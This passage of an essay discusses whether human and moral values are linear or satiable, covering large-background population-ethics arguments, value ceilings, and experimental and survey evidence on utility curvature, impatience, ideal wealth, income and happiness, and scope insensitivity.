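The background lives also make her care less about further lives. A million further lives are worth 1,000 to her if there are no others, but only 0.5 if there are a trillion others. This matters when her concern for further lives competes with her other values.

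The argument doesn't work for every curve. Suppose the planner's value is 1 − e^(−N/K), with K at a million lives. Adding n lives to a background of N then improves the world by e^(−N/K) × (1 − e^(−n/K)). The background affects only the first factor, which is the same for every option, so it never changes her choice between a safe number of lives and a gamble. She refuses every even bet in the table, whatever the prize. For the straight-line approximation to hold, n has to be small compared with the range over which marginal utility changes, not just compared with N. But with a trillion lives in the background, this planner has almost no interest in adding more, so nearly any other concern would outweigh it.

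Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove a more general result in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* and credit Carl Shulman with an earlier sketch of the idea. Suppose N existing lives have an average worth of c. Adding n lives worth w each changes the average by n(w − c)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, this is nearly proportional to n. So even on the average view, value becomes almost linear in the number of lives added, and each added life is an improvement if it is worth more than the existing average. They also show that the same is true of Hurka's theory.

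By one estimate, at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10 billion humans alive today. Counting a mouse as one-fiftieth of a human, or weighting animals by lifespan and brain cells, still leaves a background of lives we can't affect that is much larger than the present human population. That background may not be larger than the future population, since another estimate is that a civilisation spread across space could support 10^52 lives. For choices on that scale, the argument probably depends on there being other civilisations beyond our reach. They may well exist, because the whole universe appears to be at least 150 times larger than the part that humans could ever travel to, but this is speculative. Another version of the argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which almost all lives are in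 branches that we can't affect.

The practical difference can be enormous. In one example from Tarsney and Thomas, the present generation's lives are worth 1 each, and 10^17 future people could have lives worth 2 each if humanity avoids catastrophe. If nobody else ever lived, then on the average view it would be worth sacrificing 2 per cent of present well-being to cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If there were also 10^20 past animals whose lives were worth about zero, the same sacrifice would be worth making to cut the risk by one in a billion.

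A large background also makes the average view and Hurka's view much less appealing. If the existing lives are worth zero on average, adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. This is very close to the result Hurka's theory was meant to avoid.

One reply is to count only lives in the part of the universe that our actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, which is much of the appeal of judging acts by their consequences. They also show that two people who apply the average view only to the future can end up with an outcome that both consider worse than another they could have had. And even this rule leaves a large background population, because most choices hardly affect the number or welfare of wild animals over the next century.

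### Gambles and ceilings

If value is linear in good lives, a very good future can look almost worthless. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, with little suffering among animals. If it stays in our solar system, it uses one of about 10^22 stars that humanity could affect. Someone who acted on a linear view would take enormous gambles, such as giving up this utopia for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. She would also put all her spare resources into one end, finding the arrangement of matter that produces the most value for the resources it uses and repeating it as widely as possible. That arrangement might be a planet full of life, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

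People who reject the gamble may conclude that value has a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, the large-universe argument makes the view linear in practice, but if it applies only to the difference that humanity makes, value elsewhere in the universe is irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ceiling of this second kind would be low on a cosmic scale if it matched people's moral intuitions. If common-sense utopia is more than halfway to the ceiling, no prize could justify risking it on an even bet, and the other stars could add less value than the utopia already has.

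Such a low ceiling causes problems when the future contains both good and bad things. Suppose we apply a ceiling to the good and a matching limit to the bad, then subtract. If humanity settles all 10^22 stars and uses just one star's worth of resources for something bad, that cancels more than half of the greatest possible good. If we instead subtract first and apply the ceiling to what is left, a future with a million galaxies of misery and enough galaxies of happiness to offset them is no better than extinction, but adding a single common-sense utopia makes it mostly great. Forethought finds it strange that so small a change could make so large a difference. It considers applying the limits before subtracting more natural, but a mostly great future then requires eliminating almost everything bad. The essay also acknowledges that the linear view can seem fanatical.

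MacAskill and Moorhouse think any meaningful limit on how bad a world can be is implausible. If there were such a limit, adding any amount of suffering to a world close to it could be justified by a small benefit. This suggests that the value of preventing suffering is closer to linear than the value of creating happiness.

Preventing suffering has a natural end, because nobody can suffer less than not at all. If a thousand animals are in pain and each rescue matters equally, the total value rises by the same amount with each rescue until all of them are safe. Knutsson, a philosopher who gives priority to preventing misery, holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself, so a world without misery needs no more people. But he also discusses a theory that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties. An agent that followed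 this theory would put everything into prevention while any misery, or any risk of it that the agent could reduce, remained. Its goal could in principle be completed, but in practice the agent might behave much like a maximiser.

### Whether reflection makes people impartial

The approximation v(N + n) adds the lives we can affect to those we can't, so it applies only when a person values a total. A father who wants his daughter to be safe isn't valuing a total, so a trillion safe children elsewhere neither satisfy his wish nor make it less important. His wish can therefore remain satiable in a universe of any size, unless reflection turns it into a concern for children in general.

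There is a good argument that a father who cares about his sick daughter would, on reflection, also care about other sick children, and care more the more of them there are. If someone asks him why her illness is bad, he will probably mention her pain and the life she might lose. Other children's illnesses are bad for the same reasons. That she is his daughter may explain why he should help her first, but not why her pain is bad. To be consistent, he should give some weight to every child, and if each child's pain matters for the same reason, the total weight should grow with the number of children. He can still put his daughter first, but once she is safe, even a small impartial concern may decide what he does with the rest of his money. Keynes similarly thought that it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

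The best reply is that the father's love doesn't rest on a belief about what would be best for the world. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) distinguishes between wanting to do a particular good thing, such as supporting a friend, and wanting to do whatever is best. Only someone with the second aim would switch to something else on learning that it would do more good. The father may agree that every child's pain is equally bad and still not want to spend his life reducing the total. If he were willing to exchange his daughter for two equally happy strangers, we would think he had stopped loving her, not that he had reasoned well.

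History gives some support to the argument for impartiality, since many societies have abolished slavery and given rights to people they once excluded. But as Forethought notes, the people who now judge modern values to be an improvement were shaped by those values. The excluded groups also protested and went on strike on their own behalf, which people who don't yet exist can't do. And rich countries have moved away from what the total view recommends about the number of lives. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, but few Americans seem to regard the missing people as a loss.

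Reflection may also lead people in different directions. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same place in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Present agreement on health, wealth and freedom may hide such differences, because these are useful for almost any goal. If so, reflection would probably leave some people with linear concerns and others with satiable ones. Those with satiable concerns would have little use for distant galaxies and might give up their share for very little, so even a minority with linear concerns could end up controlling most of the resources.

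## Laboratory measurements of curvature and impatience

Economists have tried to measure how quickly people's actual wants level off, which arguments about what people would value on reflection can't establish. They have mostly done this by offering volunteers money on different dates or at different odds. The choices are hard to interpret because someone who takes a smaller sum today over a larger one next year may be impatient, or may simply have little use for the extra money.

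### One choice, many explanations

Suppose a woman is indifferent between $100 today and $125 in a year. If her utility is linear, $125 is worth 25 per cent more to her than $100, which exactly makes up for the wait, so her ρ is 25 per cent. If her utility is the square root of the money, $100 is worth 10 and $125 is worth about 11.18, which is only 11.8 per cent more, so her ρ is 11.8 per cent. If her η is 0.9, her ρ is 2.3 per cent. An experimenter who assumes linear utility will therefore overstate the impatience of anyone whose utility is concave.

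These figures apply if she spends the money as soon as it arrives and has nothing else to spend. The table shows the ρ that fits the same choice if she instead adds the money to other spending.

| Curvature | No other spending | $25 of other spending | $10,000 of other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| η of 0 (linear) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| η of 0.5 (square root) | 11.8% | 17.3% | 24.9% |
| η of 0.9 | 2.3% | 12.4% | 24.9% |

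The right-hand column applies to someone who spreads the money over a year's budget. Both sums are so small compared with $10,000 that her utility curve is almost straight between them, so concavity explains almost nothing. To measure her patience, an experimenter has to know both the shape of her utility curve and what other spending she adds the money to.

Estimates of generosity also depend on the assumed curvature. If a woman with $10 gives $2 to a stranger, she may care a good deal about the stranger or have little use for her last two dollars. Her gift implies that she gives the stranger's utility half the weight of her own if η is 0.5, but only one-sixteenth if η is 2. Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or diminishing marginal utility?*, used simulated data to show that the usual assumptions about curvature can badly distort estimates of altruism.

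### Using gambles to correct for curvature

One solution is to measure curvature separately. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) gave a sample of adult Danes two kinds of choices. The first kind was between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, arranged in a list where the reward for waiting rose with each row. The row at which a person switched to the later payment showed her discount rate for money. The second kind was between gambles, which showed how concave the participants' utility was. The economists then used this curvature to interpret the choices about delay.

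The gambles implied an η of about 0.74. The economists assumed that each participant added the money to 118 kroner (about $25) of ordinary daily spending. The estimated discount rate was 25.1 per cent a year when they treated utility as linear, and 10.1 per cent when they allowed for curvature. If the correction is right, diminishing marginal utility accounted for more than half of the Danes' apparent impatience.

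In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) applied the same correction to students in California, which lowered their median discount rate from 137 per cent a year to 33 per cent. The correction works only if the same utility curve describes a person's choices about gambles and about delay, an assumption the two economists could check.

### Splitting a budget over time

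Andreoni and Sprenger let 97 students divide money between an earlier and a later payment instead of making them choose one. Each student received 45 budgets of 100 tokens each and decided how many tokens from each budget to cash in on the earlier date, leaving the rest for the later one. A later token was usually worth 20 cents, and an earlier one between 10 and 20 cents. The earlier date was the day of the experiment, a week away or five weeks away, and the later date came 35, 70 or 98 days after that.

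In one common budget, a token was worth 16 cents on the earlier date or 20 cents on the later one. A fully patient student with linear utility would save every token for the later date. If her η were instead 2 and she had no other spending, she would cash in 53 tokens early to avoid having much less on one date than on the other. With an η of 0.08, she would cash in seven early. An experimenter can estimate a student's curvature from how her split responds to the interest rate, and her discount rate from how it responds to a longer delay, without using gambles.

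People may also prefer money now because they doubt that a later payment will arrive or expect it to be a nuisance to collect. To avoid this, the economists sent every payment, including the same-day ones, to the students' locked campus mailboxes. The students each got at least $5 on each date, addressed their own envelopes, and received a professor's business card in case a cheque went missing. In a survey, 97 per cent said they trusted that the money would come.

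The estimated discount rate was about 30 per cent a year, and the estimated η was only 0.08. The students showed no special preference for money paid the same day, although many earlier experiments had found one. More than a third of them never split a budget, as we would expect of people with linear utility.

These estimates also depend on assumptions about other spending. When the economists added the $7.05 a day that students said they usually spent, the estimate of η under one method rose from 0.10 to 0.29, and the discount rate fell from 37 to 25 per cent. If a student already spends $7 a day, taking nothing now and $20 later means spending $7 now and $27 later, which is much less uneven than $0 and $20. Her choice is therefore weaker evidence that she doesn't mind uneven spending.

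The same students also chose between gambles, which gave a median η of about 0.49. Across students, curvature in gambles had a correlation of only 0.07 with curvature in split budgets. This is a serious problem for the Danish correction, because the corrected rate of 33 per cent, though it looks reasonable, comes from a curve that seems unrelated to how the students spread money over time.

### Whether one curve covers both risk and time

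In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012), the same two economists tested this more directly with 80 students. Both payments were certain in some budgets, while in others each payment had a separate 50 per cent chance of arriving, which the experimenters settled by rolling a ten-sided die at the end of the session. Halving both chances halves the expected utility of every split, so by the standard theory each student should have split the tokens the same way as when both payments were certain.

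When the payments were risky rather than certain, 85 per cent of the students changed how they split the money between the two dates, and they did so in more than 80 per cent of the comparisons. Students put everything on one date in 81 per cent of choices when the payments were certain, but in only 26 per cent when they were risky. The estimated discount rate was about 30 per cent in both cases, but the students' utility looked nearly linear when the payments were certain and strongly concave when they were risky.

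Andreoni and Sprenger think people like certainty for its own sake. When only one of the two payments was certain, the students favoured it whether it came earlier or later. When neither was certain, the standard theory predicted their choices well. A liking for certainty could also explain some apparent impatience outside the laboratory, because money promised for next year may never arrive, while money in hand is certain.

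But the students had another reason to split risky budgets. A student who put everything on one date had a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing, compared with 25 per cent for one who used both dates. Splitting no longer offered this protection when a single lottery settled both payments. Cheung (2015), in a comment on *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found that the difference between risky and certain choices then shrank by half. The difference disappeared when participants chose from lists instead of dividing budgets.

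In the standard theory, an agent adds up the expected utility of each date separately, so it gains nothing from spreading risk across dates. Suppose one coin toss pays $100 this year and $100 next year on heads, and nothing on tails. Another pays $100 this year on heads and $100 next year on tails. A fully patient agent of this kind is indifferent between them. In later work, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found that people dislike having their good payments bunched together and their bad payments bunched together, so they would prefer the second toss. They seem to feel that a good year makes the next one matter less. If so, wants can level off over a lifetime as well as within a year, which Ramsey's model leaves out because it adds up the years separately.

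Schmidt argues in *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences* that the results are consistent with the standard theory, because the original analysis confused income with consumption. A student with savings need not spend a cheque on the day it arrives. If both payments are certain, she can take whichever plan pays more and spend the money when she likes. If either payment might fail, dividing the tokens makes her total wealth safer. So she could have a single utility curve for consumption and still behave as the students did. The objection is strong, but it also implies that the split budgets revealed little about how the students value consumption.

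Split budgets seem to be the better tool, at least for prediction. *Measuring Time Preferences*, an experimental comparison with the same title as the review mentioned earlier, found that both methods fitted the choices used for estimation equally well, but that split budgets predicted new choices better.

### Small sums and short delays

These measurements don't show whether people would ever have enough money. The agent in Ramsey's model with a satiation point at $200,000 a year starts out spending $40,000 a year. An extra $20 lowers its marginal utility by about 0.01 per cent, so nobody could distinguish it from an agent that wants money without limit in an experiment with $20 prizes. Similarly, a person with an η of 0.08 over $20 could still have enough at $5 million.

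The delays in these experiments are also very short. At a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, a twenty-year-old would give a benefit at sixty about one 36,000th of the weight of the same benefit today, and would hardly save for retirement. Andreoni and Sprenger note that models based on households' actual consumption imply much lower discount rates. So we probably can't apply the laboratory rate as a constant ρ over decades or centuries.

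Access to credit makes these choices even harder to interpret. The budgets paid up to 1,300 per cent a year for waiting. A student who could borrow at 20 per cent should have taken the later money whenever it paid more than that, however impatient she was, and borrowed if she wanted to spend sooner. Some of the students who never split a budget may just have been looking for the best return. But in an earlier experiment, telling people about outside interest rates and how to profit from them made them only slightly more patient, so looking for the best return can't fully explain these choices.

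Money may also be the wrong reward for measuring impatience, since people are tempted more by consumption than by payments. Other researchers have found that people choose inconsistently over time when the rewards are snacks and fruit juice to have immediately. A person could therefore be fairly patient about money but much less patient about food and drink.

### Questions about a whole income

Researchers can study larger stakes cheaply if the choices are hypothetical. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) analysed a telephone survey of 278 Americans from February 2005, 207 of whom answered the same questions again that August. Asking twice helped to separate lasting differences between people from mistakes and hesitation. The economists estimated η for four kinds of choice.

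| Kind of choice | What the respondents considered | Estimated η |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Paying $200 now or more in a year, with income steady or about to double | Median 0.6 |
| Inequality | Whether $1,000 means more to one family than a larger sum to a family with twice the income | Median between 2 and 3 |
| Risk, large stakes | A secure job, or one that might double lifetime income or cut it | Median about 5 |
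| Risk, smaller stakes | A secure job, or one that might raise lifetime income by 20% or cut it | Mean 24 |
| Altruism | Giving 5% of income to a grown child, with and without a tax credit | Median 13.2 |

The questions about time separate ρ from η by changing income. If a person's income will be the same next year, the extra she would pay to delay a bill shows her pure impatience. If her income is about to double, a dollar next year will also be worth less to her, and whatever she would pay beyond that first amount shows her curvature. A fully patient person with an η of 0.6 would be indifferent between paying $200 now and about $300 after her income doubled. With the η of 5 from the large-stakes risk questions, she would pay $6,400 later, and with the altruism figure, about $1.9 million, so no single η can describe all of these choices.

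People with high curvature in one kind of choice also did not reliably have it in the others. Answers to two sets of questions about inequality had a correlation of 0.84, and answers to two sets about risk had a correlation of 0.87, so the survey measured something stable. But the correlation between curvature in choices about risk and in choices about inequality was only about 0.3, and curvature over time was almost unrelated to the rest. These correlations are imprecise because the sample was so small, but Kimball and colleagues could rule out a single curvature that governs all of a person's choices.

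A claim that human values are concave should specify which choices it covers, because concavity in choices about risk makes people refuse large gambles, while concavity in choices about time affects how much they accumulate. A person with an η of 5 for risk and 0.6 for time would be very cautious about gambles, but in Ramsey's model her utility from consumption over time would have no ceiling. If she were fully patient, there would be no limit to how much she wanted to save, despite her caution about gambles.

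This evidence is too limited to conclude that most people are like this. The 0.6 figure comes from answers about delaying a $200 bill, and the economists assumed that each person has the same η at every income. Someone whose wants run out at $300,000 a year might give the same answers while earning $50,000. Richer and poorer respondents gave similar answers about inequality, which is weak evidence against curvature that rises with income, but those questions were about what money means to other families.

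Even for choices about risk, no single value of η fits stakes of every size. A person whose η was always 24 would refuse an even chance of unlimited wealth if losing meant a 3 per cent pay cut, and almost nobody is that timid. People seem to dislike moderate losses more than any curve with a constant η allows, and this dislike may have little to do with how much they could enjoy.

The altruism result is perhaps the most suggestive, although only parents with children aged 30 or over answered those questions, 97 of them in the first round. A high η means that the amount parents give hardly depends on what giving costs them. With η at 13.2, a subsidy that halved the cost of helping would lead a parent to raise the child's standard of living, relative to her own, by only about 5 per cent. Parents seem to have a fairly definite idea of how well off their child should be, and to lose interest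 in giving more once the child reaches that level. This fits the view that concern for particular people is satiable. It doesn't show whether a wish to help as many people as possible is also satiable, because the survey asked about one child's income and not about the number of people helped.

### Patient people with poor foresight

Even with a perfect measure of curvature, experimenters might mistake poor foresight for impatience. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, patient agents seem to discount the future because they fall back on the usual value of rewards they can't foresee clearly. Gabaix and Laibson compare this with a driver who cares all along about avoiding damage but hits a pothole because she thinks it is small until it is too late to brake.

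If rewards of some kind are worth 1 on average and α is 0.1, an agent will on average value a reward ten periods away at 2 when its true value is 3. It will value a harmful event at the same distance at 0 when its true value is −1. Poor foresight therefore makes distant dangers look milder and distant prizes look smaller. An agent that began to see further might become both more ambitious and more worried about its security.

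The model can also produce changes of mind that look like weakness of will. Suppose rewards are worth zero on average, and a woman with the same α chooses between a reward worth 10 that is one period away and one worth 12 that is five periods away. On average she values them at 9.1 and 8.0, so she takes the smaller one. Twenty periods earlier she would have valued them at 3.2 and 3.4 and planned to wait. A person with a self-control problem might have paid to bind herself to that plan, but this woman wouldn't, because she expects her later judgement to be better informed. Poor foresight alone therefore can't explain why some people lock their savings away to stop themselves from spending the money.

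Better foresight would lengthen such an agent's horizon without changing its values. If the variance of its errors fell to a tenth of its original level, an agent that had given half weight to rewards ten periods away would give the same weight to rewards a hundred periods away. With perfect foresight, it would stop discounting. Gabaix and Laibson cite research in which people acted more patiently when they had more time to think or had training in imagining the future. In one study, older workers were taught about the benefits of delaying their Social Security pensions, and a year later this had reduced early retirement by four percentage points.

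That evidence fits the model, but it doesn't show how much of people's impatience comes from poor foresight. The workers may have learned a fact about pensions without seeing their own old age any more clearly. The students in California knew how much money they would get and when, so they could have misjudged only what $20 would be worth to them a few weeks later. People would probably still be somewhat impatient even if they foresaw the future accurately.

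## What people say they want, for themselves and for others

Researchers can ask people whether they would ever have enough money, which experiments with $20 prizes can't show. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it.

### A free choice of fortune

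In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022), each person chose one of eight imaginary lotteries with equal odds of winning. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain used lotteries because people might otherwise turn down a fortune when they pictured the long hours, risky investments or crimes it would take to get one.

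Since a bigger prize cost nothing extra, anyone who would gain even slightly from more money should have chosen the $100 billion. That includes agents with strongly diminishing marginal utility, such as the one whose value approaches a ceiling of 2 without reaching it. The only good reasons to choose less are having a satiation point or thinking that too much money would do harm. The lottery is therefore a strict test of whether people ever have enough, but not of whether their wants are linear or concave.

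Most people's wants apparently have limits. Fewer than a quarter chose the top prize of $100 billion, and in 86 per cent of the countries a majority chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia a majority chose $1 million or less. The share choosing $100 billion ranged from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia, with 32 per cent in the United States. Americans were also unusual in that most wanted at least €95 million, roughly the $100 million prize, according to *So you want to be very rich?*, a news item from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

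In *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022), choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell until hardly anyone chose $1 billion, and then rose again at $100 billion. That dip would be unlikely if people were just picking large numbers. It seems more likely that some had a definite sum in mind and others wanted as much as they could get.

The specific sums people named were large. At a safe return of 4 per cent, $10 million yields $400,000 a year, twice what the agent with a satiation point wanted in Ramsey's model.

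People who chose $100 billion tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries that put the group first and accept inequality, though Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China fits this description but had very few of them. A country's level of economic development made no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people asked for modest sums only because they couldn't picture larger ones, since we would then expect people in the poorest countries to ask for the least.

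One reason to want $100 billion is to spend it on other people, since trying to end poverty or disease could use up any of the smaller prizes. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others or tackle social problems. But most would still have spent it on themselves, and they ranked helping others no higher among their values than anyone else did.

An obvious weakness of the survey is that nobody turned down real money. The wording may matter too. Someone asked "how much would your ideal life take?" might say $10 million and still accept an offer of $100 million.

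### Ideal lives

People also name limits for things other than money. For *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 8,000 people in two studies, the first in nine countries and regions and the second in 27. They asked people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem and intelligence they would choose, and how long they would live, if they could have as much of each as they liked.

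For the first five, people answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and most of the average answers were between 70 and 80. More than a third chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness. The happiness result is weaker evidence of satiation than it looks, because 100 on that scale meant never feeling sad. Someone who would want to grieve for her mother has a reason to choose less than 100, even if she would want as much happiness as possible on ordinary days.

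Participants could give any number for their ideal IQ and lifespan, with no upper limit. The average ideal IQ in the first survey was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. A diagram shown to participants labelled 130 "above average" and 160 "exceptionally gifted", which may have influenced their answers. Half the participants wanted to live no longer than 90 if they aged normally. When Hornsey and colleagues offered an imaginary pill that gave eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29 per cent wanted to live for ever.

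The pill question separates saturation from impatience better than most questions do. Discounting reduces the value of a distant year but never to zero, so even someone with a ρ of 10 per cent would rather have a good 121st year than not have it. Impatience therefore can't explain why a person would stop at 120 when she could have more years without giving anything up. She must expect the later years to be bad or worthless, or not have thought about them. The question didn't specify whether friends and family could take the pill too, and someone who imagined outliving them all might want to stop for that reason alone.

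Answers also varied with culture. Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in cultures they call holistic, meaning those shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism, because these traditions treat good and bad experiences as linked. In the second survey, ideals for the self averaged 72 out of 100 in holistic cultures and 78 elsewhere. The median ideal lifespan, assuming eternal youth, was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but mainly Muslim and Christian, had some of the highest ideals, so the difference is less likely to come from Asian respondents avoiding the ends of a scale.

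When the same people described their ideal society, the difference between cultures almost disappeared. The traditions that praise moderation seem to limit what people want for themselves more than what they want for everyone.

### Income and everyday happiness

Another approach is to compare how happy people are at different incomes. A person may want money for her children or for its prestige without expecting it to make her happier, so happiness isn't the same as utility in the economist's sense. But if happiness stopped rising at some income, people earning that much would lose one common reason for wanting more.

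In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses from Americans to yes-or-no questions about whether they had felt happy, sad or worried the day before. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He used an app to ask 33,391 employed Americans, at random moments, how they felt on a scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

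That straight line still shows diminishing marginal utility, because income is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Every doubling of income has the same width on that scale, so a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 is as wide as a rise from $200,000 to $400,000. The straight line means that both rises add the same amount of happiness, although the second takes ten times as much money. This corresponds to a curvature, η, of 1. When Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* replots the results against ordinary dollars, the line flattens as income rises.

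In Killingsworth's data, median happiness was about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The table shows what a logarithmic line with that rise implies. Its last row extends the line beyond the data.

| Household income | Points added by doubling it | Points added by another $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.2 | 0.91 |
| $50,000 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
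| $250,000 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| $1 million | 1.2 | 0.02 |

On this line, each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness, so happiness is a concave function of income with no satiation point. Measured happiness must level off eventually because the scale ends at 100. Someone earning $250,000 a year who wanted ten more points would need about eight doublings, to over $60 million a year.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that happiness levels off at an income of about $100,000 only for the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. They suggest that money does little for the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement and depression. For people in the middle, happiness kept rising with the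 logarithm of income, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. The earlier study had missed this because most people gave the happiest possible answers to its yes-or-no questions, so their answers could not show any further increase in happiness. All these effects are small. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

Two later papers reached different results. The three researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the new data. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found no strong evidence that happiness levels off even among the unhappiest people, and no sign that it does so below $200,000. Bennedsen (2024),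 in *Income and emotional well-being*, a separate paper with the same main title, kept the assumption of a single break but estimated its position from the data. The best-fitting break was between $175,000 and $250,000, and happiness was flat above it for both happy and unhappy people.

Both reanalyses leave the range above $200,000 uncertain, so they disagree less than they seem to. Only about 9 per cent of the sample had household incomes of $250,000 or more, grouped into three broad brackets. A plateau there may be real, or it may result from the small number of observations.

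In *Money and Happiness*, however, Killingsworth (2024) compared the original sample with 2,129 millionaires and 49 very wealthy people, and found both groups more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports average life satisfaction of just above 4 out of 7 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes.

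This is evidence against a satiation point but not against diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a low income is $15,000 and a middle one is $75,000, five times as much. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, three more gains in happiness of the same size would take three more fivefold increases, to about $9.4 million a year. Each dollar above $75,000 would then add, on average, about a fiftieth as much happiness as each dollar between $15,000 and $75,000. The wealthy also answered only a question about their lives as a whole, not about their feelings from moment to moment. Macmillan Learning reports that among millionaires, further wealth predicts very little of the difference in happiness. None of these comparisons shows that the money caused the happiness, since cheerful people may earn more.

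A deeper problem is that people may not report their happiness in proportion to what they feel. If someone who feels twice as good moves the slider only a little, reports will level off even when happiness doesn't. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) try to address this by using response times. People usually answer faster when their feelings are stronger, so a quick "rather happy" suggests more happiness than a slow one. The study compared 3,743 people in three income groups. If extra income adds less and less happiness, people in the middle group should be happier on average than a suitable mixture of the poorest and richest groups. The data were consistent with this and clearly inconsistent with the opposite. But the top group started at $70,000, so the test can't detect a satiation point above that.

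The evidence for concavity is therefore fairly good. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (2025) supports it with algorithms that could fit any curve to German, British and American data and produced a nearly logarithmic one. The evidence that happiness stops rising above some level of income is weak.

Some of what money adds may be security. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, a feeling of control over one's life accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and happiness, and trouble paying bills accounted for 38 per cent. (The two overlap.)

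### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists also ask people what they would pay to protect animals or wild places that have no market price. Courts and governments have used this method, called contingent valuation, to estimate the monetary damage from oil spills. If people care about each additional animal as much as the first, they should offer much more to save a larger number.

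People often say they would pay about the same for a large benefit as for a smaller one. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. At the first group's rate of 4 cents a bird, saving 200,000 would be worth $8,000. Even if value rose only with the square root of the number of birds, it would be worth $800. Tight budgets can't explain why the offers were so similar, since most households that could pay $80 could also pay much more than $88. In similar surveys, people offered about the same amount to protect a wilderness of 0.7 million acres as one of 1.3 million.

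The bird study has well-known defects. Participants also heard that 2,000 birds were much less than 1 per cent of the population and that 200,000 were about 2 per cent. Someone who cared about the survival of the species, and not about each bird, could reasonably have treated all three plans as minor. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that people are usually more sensitive to size than this. It also points out that Exxon sponsored a collection of research critical of the method, and that several critics, including Desvousges and Kahneman, testified for oil and chemical companies before a government panel that Kenneth Arrow co-chaired. These companies stood to gain if courts distrusted the surveys, though that doesn't make the critics wrong.

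In other surveys, people offered more when more was at stake, though rarely in proportion. Norwegians offered an average of 1,869 kroner to avoid a very large oil spill and 1,086 to avoid a small one. The dispute over such surveys has lasted for decades. According to the OECD, the economist Jerry Hausman was still calling the method "hopeless" in 2012, because he thought people invent their answers on the spot.

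The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Diminishing concern for each additional life doesn't explain the difference, because saving a given number of lives should still be worth the same whichever disease threatened them. People seem to have been judging the institute by the proportion of threatened lives it would save.

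In another experiment, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people who had just earned $5 could give some of it to charity. They gave an average of $2.38 when they read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. When they read both, they gave $1.43. However little each additional person adds to our concern, learning that more people need help shouldn't make Rokia's hunger matter less. The statistics probably weakened the feeling that had prompted people to give.

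### Telling a full heart from a blank number

A flat response to numbers might mean that people's concern really does stop growing as the numbers rise, or that they don't take in how large the numbers are. They might also be paying for the satisfaction of having helped, which can be the same whether they help 2,000 birds or 200,000. These explanations lead to different predictions about how people will behave with more information or time to think.

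If the shoppers' answers did express a concave value, saving the first 2,000 birds would be worth $80 to them, and saving another 198,000 only $8. An economist could check this with an adding-up test, by telling a new group that a plan to save 2,000 birds was already in place and asking what they would pay to save 198,000 more. If each additional bird matters less to them, they should offer about $8. If they ignore the number or are paying to feel helpful, they will offer about $80 again, and the two amounts will add up to about $160, far more than the $88 for saving all 200,000 at once.

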